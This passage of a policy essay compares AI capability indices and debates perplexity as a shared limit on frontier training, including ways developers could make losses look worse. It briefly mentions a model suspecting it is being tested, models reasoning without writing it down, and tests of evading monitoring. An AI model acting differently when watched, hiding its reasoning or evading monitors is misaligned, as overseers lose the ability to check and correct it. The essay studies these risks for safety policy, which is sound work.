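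Settings also affect comparisons between companies. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public configurations, so part of the 3-point gap may come from the settings. On Epoch AI's index, the two models roughly tied.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* takes the inference a step further by converting AECI scores into estimates of METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. This works as long as benchmark scores and the ability to complete long tasks keep rising together as they have before. A new inference method that helped with one much more than the other would make the conversion inaccurate, and readers couldn't tell from the index alone.

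Outsiders cannot easily check how Anthropic interprets such evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not have settled the matter.

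### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the predictive losses of OpenAI's models and argued for basing shared safety standards on perplexity, which expresses the same quantity on another scale. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies adopt evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure.

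Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It covers a wide range of text in a single number, it saturates more slowly than benchmark scores, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A very low value could therefore be a warning sign of abilities that no test has yet revealed.

Perplexity also leaves out inference-time reasoning, because developers measure it on the base model. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes in its summary of Pachocki's argument that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. On Epoch AI's index, they are 27 points apart.

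Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Some of his best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives the losses OpenAI published and the scores on Anthropic's index.

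| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

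This is a strong objection to loss as the only limit, though the comparison relies on an index. If reasoning gains are partly strategy, o3's 12-point lead doesn't mean it was ahead of GPT-4.5 on every ability. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 47% for o1 and 38% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, was therefore well ahead of o1 on recall, although o1 scored higher on the index. Loss may be a fair guide to what a model knows but not to what it can work out.

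The comparison is imperfect because o1 also beat GPT-4o at recall, even though they have the same loss. Reasoning may help recall a little, or the models' training may have differed in other ways.

Loss and the index have also diverged in the other direction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit calibrated on the old relationship between loss and benchmark scores would therefore have been out of date within a year.

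How much a cap on perplexity would slow progress is uncertain. At a fixed perplexity, open-weight models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Ivanov infers that if the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress on the index. Ivanov calls this assumption far from certain, especially because companies under a cap could seek gains only in later training and inference. On the strategy view, the average would also hide differences between abilities, since a cap might considerably slow the growth of factual knowledge but hardly affect contest mathematics.

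Developers could also make their losses look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but developers could use subtler methods, such as changing how training winds down or training for a slightly different objective. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that such changes would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a finished model look weaker on a capability index is harder, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

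Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining could encourage heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Mistakes in the rewards can teach a model bad behavior, and long training magnifies them. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest model to 2.67 for the strongest, where lower is better. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to suspect a test. OpenAI's concern that better pretraining lets models reason more without writing it down is a reason to limit pretraining, and the audits don't establish which risk is larger.

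Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit as a start that others could strengthen later. They doubt it would be enough, because they find it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the limit, so progress could be very fast if someone abandoned it.

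Anthropic proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would suit a mixed answer, because loss would help track what pretraining contributes and the index would register most of the gains from reasoning. But a strategy gain on a task that the index doesn't cover could go unnoticed unless it also improved a model's ability to evade monitors or do AI research.

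### Acting as if gains were general

When a model improves sharply with reasoning and nobody has tested a particular dangerous ability, one policy is to assume that this ability has improved as much as the others. If that assumption is wrong, the developer adds safeguards it didn't need, which is a less serious mistake than wrongly assuming a narrow gain, because then the public may face a serious attack.

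The comparison fits in one line. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > cost of safeguards

Precautions are worthwhile whenever p exceeds 5% if the harm they would prevent is twenty times their cost. The present evidence on reasoning gains is too mixed to put p at 5% or lower for an ability that resembles mathematics or programming, though p might be that low for pure recall.

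False alarms also do harm. Suppose a developer assumes the gain is general and concludes that twenty untested abilities have all crossed their thresholds. If the gain is really strategy and only four have crossed, sixteen of the alarms are false. Filters on biology would block vaccine researchers, and filters on hacking would block people who repair security flaws. Staff who had seen sixteen false alarms might also ignore a real one.

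The developer can avoid most of this cost by responding to an alarm with a test before adding safeguards. Suppose a proper test costs one unit and a full set of safeguards costs fifty. Adding safeguards for all twenty abilities costs 1,000 units, while testing all twenty and protecting only the four that have crossed their thresholds costs 220. The developer would need temporary restrictions while the tests run, and some tests will give wrong results. If the model's weights will be public, the developer has to finish the tests before release.

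However, assuming that gains are general is not always the cautious choice. In the Qwen3 experiment, reasoning improved the smaller model's log-odds by an average of 1.4 across the five benchmarks. A developer who expected that gain everywhere would have overestimated the improvement in academic subjects (0.4) and badly underestimated the improvement on AIME (3.0). If reasoning helps with a dangerous task as much as it helps with AIME, a developer who assumes the average gain will greatly underestimate the model's performance on that task.

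A safer rule is to assume that an untested ability has improved by at least the average amount or, if it involves many steps that a model can check, by as much as the most improved task of that kind. This will produce even more false alarms than the simple general assumption, which is another reason to respond first with a test. Once the developer has measured the dangerous ability at several thinking levels, those results should replace the assumption, even if they show a smaller gain.
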